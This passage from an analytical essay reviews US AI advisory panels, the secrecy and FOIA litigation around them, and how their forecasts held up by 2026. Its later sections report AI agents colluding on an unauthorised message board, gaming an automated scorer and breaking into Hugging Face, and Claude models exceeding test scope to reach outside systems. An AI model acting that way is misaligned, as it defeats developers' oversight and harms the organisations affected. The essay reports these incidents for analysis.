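People in the same discipline can also disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all helped to develop deep learning, but LeCun has dismissed the fears of catastrophe that the other two take seriously. A panel that adds one machine learning researcher gains technical knowledge, but on catastrophe it mostly gains that person's opinion. It would learn more from two researchers who disagree, provided it published both views.

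Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained in March 2026 that PCAST did not have "a single biologist". He was worried about American biotechnology in general, but seven months later the task force made biosecurity one of the three subjects of the council's report on AI risk. The council could add biologists as members or outside advisers, but that would not guarantee attention to the misuse of AI in biology. Biden's council had a much wider range of scientists, and its working group still left that subject to other federal offices.

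## What secrecy withheld

JASON's 2017 report on AI does not name its authors, so readers cannot weigh the authors' interests. Advisory bodies have also held back findings, met in private, and heard from companies without telling the public what they learned.

| What the public could not see | AI example | What outsiders know anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | JASON's 2023 "letter study" of AI | That it took place, but not what it found or whether it is classified |
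| Meetings | The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), until July 2020 | Dates of the main meetings, a rough count of briefings and some records released later |
| Members | JASON's 2017 study of AI | The 17 people who briefed the panel |
| Information from companies | The NSCAI's private meetings with technology firms and defence contractors | Some of the companies' names |

No public document appears to reveal a classified conclusion about the dangers of advanced AI. This is weak evidence that no such conclusion exists, because one that was kept secret would also be missing from public documents.

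### The lawsuit over the AI commission

On 22 February 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, asked the Pentagon for the NSCAI's records, access to its meetings and its first report, which was already overdue. The Pentagon acknowledged the request six days later but refused to expedite it. The Pentagon was probably the wrong place to ask, since Congress had funded the commission with Pentagon money without making it part of the Pentagon.

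The commission released its first report, four pages long, that summer. EPIC pointed out that it did not mention the risks of AI, the laws of war or escalation, although Congress had told the commissioners to consider all three. On 11 September EPIC sent a request to the commission itself, and 16 days later it sued. By then the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings without publishing any notices, agendas or minutes.

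The court first had to decide whether the Freedom of Information Act, which applies only to agencies, covered the commission. The government argued that it did not, because the commission only gave advice. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, McFadden (2019) ruled against the government on 3 December, writing that it was inviting him not to read the act literally. Congress had set up the commission as an "establishment" in the executive branch, and the act's definition of an agency includes such establishments. In the same law, Congress had expressly exempted another new commission, on cyber security, but not this one.

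The government then reversed its argument, saying that because the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which requires open meetings. The same judge rejected this on 1 June 2020 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He found that the commission was an agency only under the Freedom of Information Act's unusually broad definition, and that nothing prevented such a body from being an advisory committee too. The commission would have to release existing records on request under the Freedom of Information Act, and announce its meetings and publish its papers as it went along under FACA.

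The government also argued that the commissioners were exempt because they were permanent part-time federal employees. The judge replied that they were temporary, since they were appointed for the life of a temporary commission, and noted that they all had other jobs. He also quoted an earlier court's warning that the act "would be rather easy to avoid" if officials could simply put private citizens on the payroll for a few days.

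The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, 16 months after its first private one. The case ended in July 2021 with a settlement over EPIC's legal fees.

### What the commission's records showed

The commission gave EPIC 14 batches of records between January 2020 and February 2021, and several other agencies released a few more. They give only a partial picture of who briefed the commissioners:

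- IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, had prepared a presentation called "Artificial Intelligence and Threats".
- The White House science office released a presentation on American AI policy with parts of it blacked out.
- An outside presenter, whom EPIC does not name, had recommended AI tools for screening job applicants.
- Some of the later batches consisted largely of commissioners' emails, including those of Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Jassy of Amazon Web Services and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud.

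According to EPIC, the commission held more than 200 closed meetings with technology firms, defence contractors and others before its interim report of November 2019. EPIC elsewhere calls these "briefings", so the figure is not comparable with the 13 formal meetings. The commission had publicly named only some of the organizations and businesses it consulted. The records suggest that industry had a great deal of access, but EPIC's summaries do not show which companies had the most or what they told the commissioners.

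The records also showed that chairman Eric Schmidt's ethics disclosure form was 38 pages long, while such forms are usually about a dozen. The length suggests that he had many financial interests but does not show that any of them affected his advice.

EPIC's summaries reflect its own concerns. For example, it noted that the first records from the commission's working groups mentioned the privacy risks of AI only once. It did not report whether anyone had briefed the commissioners on loss of control, and may not have looked for such briefings.

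The commissioners added their warning about more general AI after the January 2021 draft, and outsiders could see the change only because that draft was public. Public comments may have prompted the addition, or the commissioners may have made it on their own.

### Why JASON can work in private

FACA probably does not cover JASON, and the closest precedent is a case about food safety. The Food and Drug Administration had hired a federation of biology societies to advise it, and the federation assembled a panel of seven experts. In *Food Chemical News v. Young*, an appeals court held that FACA did not cover the panel, because the federation had proposed it, chosen its members and set its agenda, and would review its work (Ginsburg 1990).

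JASON also works through a contractor, MITRE, and its own steering committee chooses the members, according to SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*. But JASON writes its own reports, whereas the federation was to write the final report for its panel. The Pentagon's contract also exists to support JASON in particular, whereas the Food and Drug Administration had not asked for a panel. In 2019 Congress directed the Pentagon to use JASON "on an ongoing basis", as the Federation of American Scientists reported. A challenger could argue that these differences make JASON "closely tied" to the government, the Supreme Court's description of the groups that FACA covers. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

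Even if JASON is outside FACA, anyone can still ask an agency for the JASON reports in its files. Agencies have often refused, including when the reports were unclassified:

- In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, refused on appeal to release a 2016 report called "Counterspace". It said the report was part of internal deliberations and contained information subject to arms export controls, according to the Federation of American Scientists.
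- In February 2021 the Department of Defense (2021) withheld all 528 pages that it had found in response to a request made six years earlier. It cited a law on technical data with military or space uses, and the official who made the decision was its own JASON programme manager. The request was for unclassified reports from 2013 and 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Security News* (2021).
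- The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had an unclassified JASON report on satellite performance. After someone requested it, the government classified it.

Judging by their titles, none of these reports was mainly about AI, but an unclassified study of AI could face the same obstacles.

The National Academies have to disclose more than JASON. GAO's *Federal Research* (1998) explains that an agency may not use advice from an academy committee unless the public can see notice of the committee's appointments, minutes of its closed meetings, its final report and the names of the outside reviewers. Under such a rule, JASON could still have met in private in 2016, but readers would have known who was on its AI panel.

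### JASON's unreleased work on AI

The only trace of the 2023 study is an acknowledgement in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy 2023* (2024), where Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues thank members of the "2023 JASON AI Letter Study" committee, who had been able to review and comment on the strategy. JASON has called some of its short assessments "letter reports", so this one was probably short too. The study may have been about using AI in nuclear weapons work, as the strategy is, but the acknowledgement does not identify who commissioned it or what question it addressed.

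The Federation of American Scientists' list of public JASON reports does not include the study. The newest reports on the list date from January 2022, so the omission is only weak evidence that the study was never made public.

Report numbers give a rough idea of how much else is missing. JASON's AI report is task 3 of 2016, and the highest task number on the Federation's list for that year is 13. If JASON numbered its tasks in order, it had at least 13 that year. The list includes five, so at least eight are missing. "Counterspace" is probably one, and any of the others could have involved AI. The Federation calls its list a selection, so some of the missing reports may be public elsewhere. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* puts JASON's output at 12 to 15 reports a year, which fits the numbering.

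Spending figures are less helpful. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition* reports that MITRE received $34.4 million under its 2014 to 2019 contract, but this total covers studies on every subject. There is also no obvious office to ask. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) quotes an official who explained that any government agency could commission a study by adding an order to the main contract, so someone looking for JASON's work on AI may have to guess which agency paid for it.

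### Candour, sensitive facts and outside checks

Supporters of secrecy argue that it lets advisers be frank with a sponsor and see what they otherwise could not, such as a weapon's flaws or a company's unreleased product.

The argument about sensitive facts is sound, but it justifies withholding only those facts, not a whole study. Congress required the NSCAI to publish its reports but let it put secret material in a classified annex. Neither argument justifies keeping a panel's members anonymous, except perhaps where their names would reveal a secret project.

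The argument that secrecy makes advisers franker is harder to assess. Private advice protects a panel from public anger, but the sponsor can still hire other advisers. Finkbeiner compared JASON to a freelancer with repeat customers, and wrote that it makes sure its expertise fits the questions those customers ask. Such a group may answer bluntly but still be reluctant to tell a customer that it has asked the wrong question.

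Critics of secrecy argue that outsiders cannot correct advice they never see, and that a sponsor can choose to publish only what suits it, much as the nuclear weapons agency did with JASON's work on plutonium pits.

The best-known AI reports by JASON and the Defense Science Board (DSB) are a useful test of both arguments because they were public and contain little about catastrophic risk. JASON's study used only unclassified material, so classification does not explain why its report covers the subject so briefly.

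The Federation of American Scientists noticed the gap in the DSB's study soon after its release, but by then the study was finished and the Pentagon already had the recommendations. If a draft had been public, an outsider who saw the gap could at least have asked the panel to fill it.

JASON's report somewhat supports the argument about frankness. The panel advised against spending much on AGI, which its sponsor wanted to develop, so the panel probably believed what it wrote about catastrophe and was not playing down the risk to please the sponsor.

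Both panels did most of their work in private, so their reports cannot show what open meetings would have changed. The British House of Lords committee worked largely in public and also set superintelligence aside, so open hearings were not enough to get the subject taken seriously in 2017. The sponsors' questions and most experts' beliefs about AGI at the time explain the omission better than secrecy does.

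### The reports nobody can read

This account relies on the reports that sponsors released, which may differ systematically from the ones they withheld. Of the ten JASON reports that the Federation lists from April 2020 to January 2022, four are about the census or the Census Bureau's data. As a group of defence advisers, JASON is very unlikely to have spent two-fifths of its time on the census. Civilian agencies probably publish more of what they commission than defence agencies do.

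A similar bias could badly distort the record on AI. Suppose advisers wrote 20 studies of AI, and six of them, or 30 per cent, warned of severe danger. If sponsors released ten of the 14 reassuring studies but only one of the warnings, the share among released studies would be 9 per cent. If sponsors who wanted money for safety research instead released five of each, it would be 50 per cent.

There is no good way to tell the direction of the real bias. Classified studies often start from a narrow question about one weapon or one adversary, so they may cover human extinction even less than the public studies do. But they may also have drawn on test results and accidents that companies and armed forces do not publish, and this evidence could have led to more concern about loss of control.

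The public record therefore supports the claim that JASON played down existential risk in its 2017 report. But at least some of what American defence advisers wrote about AI is not public, so the record is not enough to conclude that they generally thought the risk was small.

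## How the assessments compare with what happened

Hindsight makes it hard to compare the published reports fairly with later events. A long report nearly always contains a sentence that looks foolish decades later, and often one vague enough to look prophetic. It is fairer to write down what a panel claimed, what period the claim covered and what would count as right before looking at what happened. Many of the best-known claims about AI are hard to judge this way because they lack a date or a definition of what was predicted.

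Recommendations should be judged separately from forecasts. JASON misjudged where general ability would come from, but its advice that the Pentagon spend modestly on AGI may still have been good, because private companies paid for most of the work that followed.

### Scoring one forecast

In October 2016 a White House report put general AI "at least decades" away. The passage, which MIRI reprinted, gives no probability, so anyone scoring it has to assume one. The report's cover letter called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. If that means a 10 per cent chance, split evenly between the two decades, the chance of arrival by October 2026 was 5 per cent. This figure is one reading of the officials' words, and 1 per cent or 15 per cent would also be defensible.

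The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so 0 is the best possible score and 1 the worst.

- If general AI had not arrived by October 2026, the score is (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025.
- If it had arrived, the score is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025.

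A forecaster who had no idea and said 50 per cent would score 0.25 whether or not the event happened. Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to give the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is p and a forecaster says q, the average score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p.

The survey that the White House report cited gave general AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, which works out at about 21 per cent by October 2026. That forecast would score 0.04 if general AI had not arrived by then, slightly worse than the officials' score, and 0.63 if it had, much better than theirs.

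Which case applies depends on the definition. The White House's definition required behaviour at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". By late 2026, AI could do some expert work without human help. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network that the institute had built to be hard to attack.

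The same generation of systems was still worse than people at some ordinary parts of research. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Investigators who studied a large group of OpenAI agents that summer found "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers", according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

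If "the full range" means every cognitive task, general AI had not arrived and the forecast scores 0.0025. If it means matching an ordinary adult at most work done on a computer, a reader could reasonably say that general AI had arrived, and the forecast scores 0.9025. The strict reading fits the officials' wording better, so their forecast was probably right for its first decade. Their claim about 20 years covers the period to late 2036.

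The reasoning in the 2016 US report has held up less well. "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and said that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow methods had made little headway. Developers have since made substantial progress toward general AI by scaling up one of those methods, the neural network.

A single score is also weak evidence of whether someone forecasts well, because events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in 20. Judging how well the panels forecast would take dozens of probabilities, but they published almost none.

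### Eleven claims

| Claim | Period covered | A fair test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC, 1966: no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation | Not stated; probably some years | Nobody translates general text usefully by machine in that time | Mostly right, partly because the research lost its funding |
| Lighthill, 1973: chess programs play like good club amateurs and owe it mainly to human knowledge | The present | The strength of programs in 1972 | Accurate, but a poor guide to the next 25 years |
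| Lighthill, 1973: no highly general learning system in the twentieth century | To the end of 2000 | No such system by then | Right |
| Parnas, 1985: nobody could have good reason to trust the software for a full missile defence | None | A complete system earns justified trust before its first battle | Untested, because nobody built the system |
| Defense Science Board (DSB), 2016: autonomy has reached a "tipping point" in value | The present | The board offered no measure | Too vague to judge |
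| JASON, 2017: AGI is not advancing quickly, and deep learning may affect it only modestly | None | General ability does not come out of mainstream deep learning | Right about 2016, wrong about deep learning |
| JASON, 2017: engineers lack ways to verify neural networks | The present | Whether anyone can establish how a network behaves outside its tests | Right, and still true in 2026 |
| National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), 2021: the Pentagon should be "AI-ready" by 2025 | 2025 | The commission listed changes but no pass mark | A goal, not a forecast |
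| NSCAI, 2021: China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade | To March 2031 | Chinese systems are clearly ahead | Not yet due; American models led in late 2026 |
| British officials, 2023: five scenarios for 2030 | 2030 | Whether the set includes what happens | Useful so far, though capable agents came early |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025: future systems might escape human control | None | Whether tests or incidents point that way | Right about the kind of risk, soon out of date on ability |

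ALPAC's verdict is hard to judge because the report helped to end the research that might have proved it wrong. The first steady successes in machine translation were narrow. By the late 1970s, a program was translating Canadian weather forecasts, which use a small vocabulary and few kinds of sentence.

Lighthill's remarks on chess described the programs of his time, and it was a mistake to read them as a limit on later ones. The search program that beat the world champion in 1997 still got much of its chess knowledge from people, as Lighthill would have expected, but in 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game from its rules alone and beat one of the strongest existing programs. His forecast about general systems is the only claim in the table that had a clear deadline and was correct when that deadline arrived.

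The chairs of the Defense Science Board also made the more specific claim that autonomous capabilities were "readily available to allies and adversaries alike", and the board cited cheap drones as examples. Both sides in Ukraine have used cheap drones in enormous numbers since 2022. People steer many of those drones, so the war supports the board's warning about availability better than its warning about autonomy.

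The NSCAI's statement about China is harder to judge than its ten-year limit suggests, because it says only that China had what it needed to overtake the United States. If China has not done so by 2031, the commissioners could still say that it had been able to.

A set of scenarios without probabilities can still be judged by whether it included what later happened. The British set passed an early test, because one of its scenarios resembled what OpenAI's agents did in 2026. However, the officials had imagined open-source developers building such agents, and the real ones ran inside a leading laboratory.

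### Errors about what machines could do

ALPAC, JASON and the White House all judged a field partly by the limits of its current methods. This worked well for describing the present but badly for longer-term forecasts. JASON made the most serious mistake when it treated the narrowness of 2016's neural networks as a reason to look for AGI elsewhere, in a small research area that was making little progress. Mainstream deep learning then produced systems that could write, translate, program and prove theorems.

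The panels had historical grounds for this mistake. Herbert Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion had been 30 years too early, and the machines that some of Lighthill's correspondents expected by 2000 had not appeared. For half a century, panels that doubted the enthusiasts had usually been right, so in 2016 it was reasonable to give that record some weight, though less reasonable to treat the doubt as settled.

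At least one critic thought at the time that the White House was underestimating AI's impact. In November 2016, Hibbard (2016) complained in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the White House had repeated a comparison between AI and advances in mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons, and suspected that officials were knowingly understating AI's impact to avoid alarming the public. His comparisons are too sweeping to check against events, but by 2026 AI's effects already went well beyond those of a better phone.

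### Errors about speed

Predicting the pace of progress has been hard even for people who test the models. AISI tests whether AI can break into a series of simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

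AISI then built harder tests. The hardest, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike earlier tests it had no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the test, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

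The models had some advantages that a real attacker might not have. AISI made clear that they ran with their safeguards off. A setup error also gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. The result is better evidence of how fast ability had grown since April than of what would happen in an attack on a well-run company.

AISI had already corrected itself once. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then did better still, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, task length grows 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

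AISI made errors even with direct access to the models, which makes the errors of the 2016 and 2017 panels, which had no such access, look less like carelessness. AISI's errors also count against relying on an early warning, as the White House did when it proposed to watch for milestones.

Anthropic had set a warning threshold of this sort for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If a developer and an evaluator with access to its private data can disagree about whether a model has passed a milestone, a White House committee that relies on voluntary reports would probably find out late.

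### Harms that the panels left out

Brier scores measure the accuracy of probability forecasts, so they can't account for risks a panel failed to mention. Such an omission may still do more damage than a wrong date, because people are less likely to prepare for a danger the report leaves out.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of these assessments. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that coordinated the attack over several days on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack (summarized in TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate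 probe over Hugging Face breach*). The investigators thought the agents' main motive was to learn how OpenAI's software scored their work.

The American reports of 2016 to 2021 contained little that would have prepared a reader for this. The DSB worried about hackers, and about machines that develop beyond what their tests covered, but not about large numbers of agents working together against their developer's wishes. The NSCAI mostly used "loss of control" to mean that the wrong people had got hold of a weapon. JASON discussed control as an engineering problem, separately from any threat to humanity.

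Later panels' assessments were closer to what happened. In 2023 British officials listed cooperation with other AI systems among the abilities that would make a loss of control more likely. In 2024 the Chinese standards committee warned, without offering evidence, that AI might acquire resources by itself. The International AI Safety Report had also covered loss of control before any such incident.

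It would be unfair to expect a 2016 panel to describe AI agents that nobody had built, but fairer to expect it to notice that a machine might earn its reward in an unintended way. That idea was already in print, and the White House was citing it.

### Sound warnings that changed little

In 2016 the White House described a cleaning robot that switches off its own vision because its designers reward it for seeing no mess. This example of reward hacking was a good guide to what happened ten years later. Nick Bostrom's institute had told the White House that research on the problem was ready to start. SC Media UK reported that in 2026 the OpenAI agents' message board was largely about tricking the automated scorer to get past supposedly impossible challenges. Researchers had studied reward hacking throughout the decade, but developers kept making their agents more capable without having solved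 it.

The main American society of AI researchers had suggested limiting the speed and scale of AI decisions in some settings, but no such general limit appears to have become American law. TechSpot reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the attacking agents took between 9 and 13 July, roughly one every 25 seconds on average.

JASON deserves the most credit for its warning about reliability. The Federation of American Scientists, in a summary at the time, quoted JASON's description of neural networks as "almost unknowably intricate", with ways of failing that people had little intuition about. JASON thought this could be a roadblock to military use, and six years later the Air Force's testing of AI was still largely ad hoc.

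A review from October 2026 suggests that the problem has lasted and become more serious. Anthropic had argued in a report that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well, and judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

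METR's review was fairly light. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. JASON had mostly worried that a network would mistake one object for another, while METR's reviewers also had to consider whether a model might work against the people using it. In both cases, people could observe what the system did in tests but had no reliable way to tell what it would do elsewhere.

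### Judging claims about catastrophe

AI has not caused a catastrophe on the scale that Stephen Hawking or the signatories of the 2023 statement feared. This is only weak evidence that JASON and the House of Lords assessed the risk correctly, because rare events can be absent for many years even when the risk is real. Suppose one person thinks AI cannot cause a catastrophe, and another thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of one each year. The first is certain that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, while the second gives this a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. If an observer gave the two views equal weight at the start, then after ten years without a catastrophe they would still give the second view a weight of 0.904 ÷ (1 + 0.904), or about 47 per cent. The evidence is even weaker if the danger grows with the systems' abilities, because those abilities were limited for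 most of the period.

Incidents are limited evidence too. Suppose people who expect a catastrophe had put the chance of something like the Hugging Face break-in at twice the figure given by people who do not. Someone who thought the first group had a 10 per cent chance of being right should raise that to about 18 per cent after the break-in, which is a real change but far from proof.

The details of incidents matter more than their number. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case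 as severe.

The company at one point told Congress that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this position, according to a critic's list included in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The misconfiguration explains how a model reached the internet but only partly explains what it did there, since a model that believes it is in a simulation may have no reason to hold back.

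In a separate AISI test, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access, so misconfiguration explains even less of what happened. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), in ways that affected real people and organizations. The safeguards on Anthropic's generally released models were off, so the figure does not measure how often the public would see such behaviour.

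After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI similarly said that its models' tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold in the set-up it uses for ChatGPT (quoted in Defense One, 2026). This is somewhat reassuring about the public product, though a hundredfold drop could still leave many cases if enough people use it. It is much less reassuring about agents inside a laboratory, where the break-in began. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote of the next generation of models that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory".
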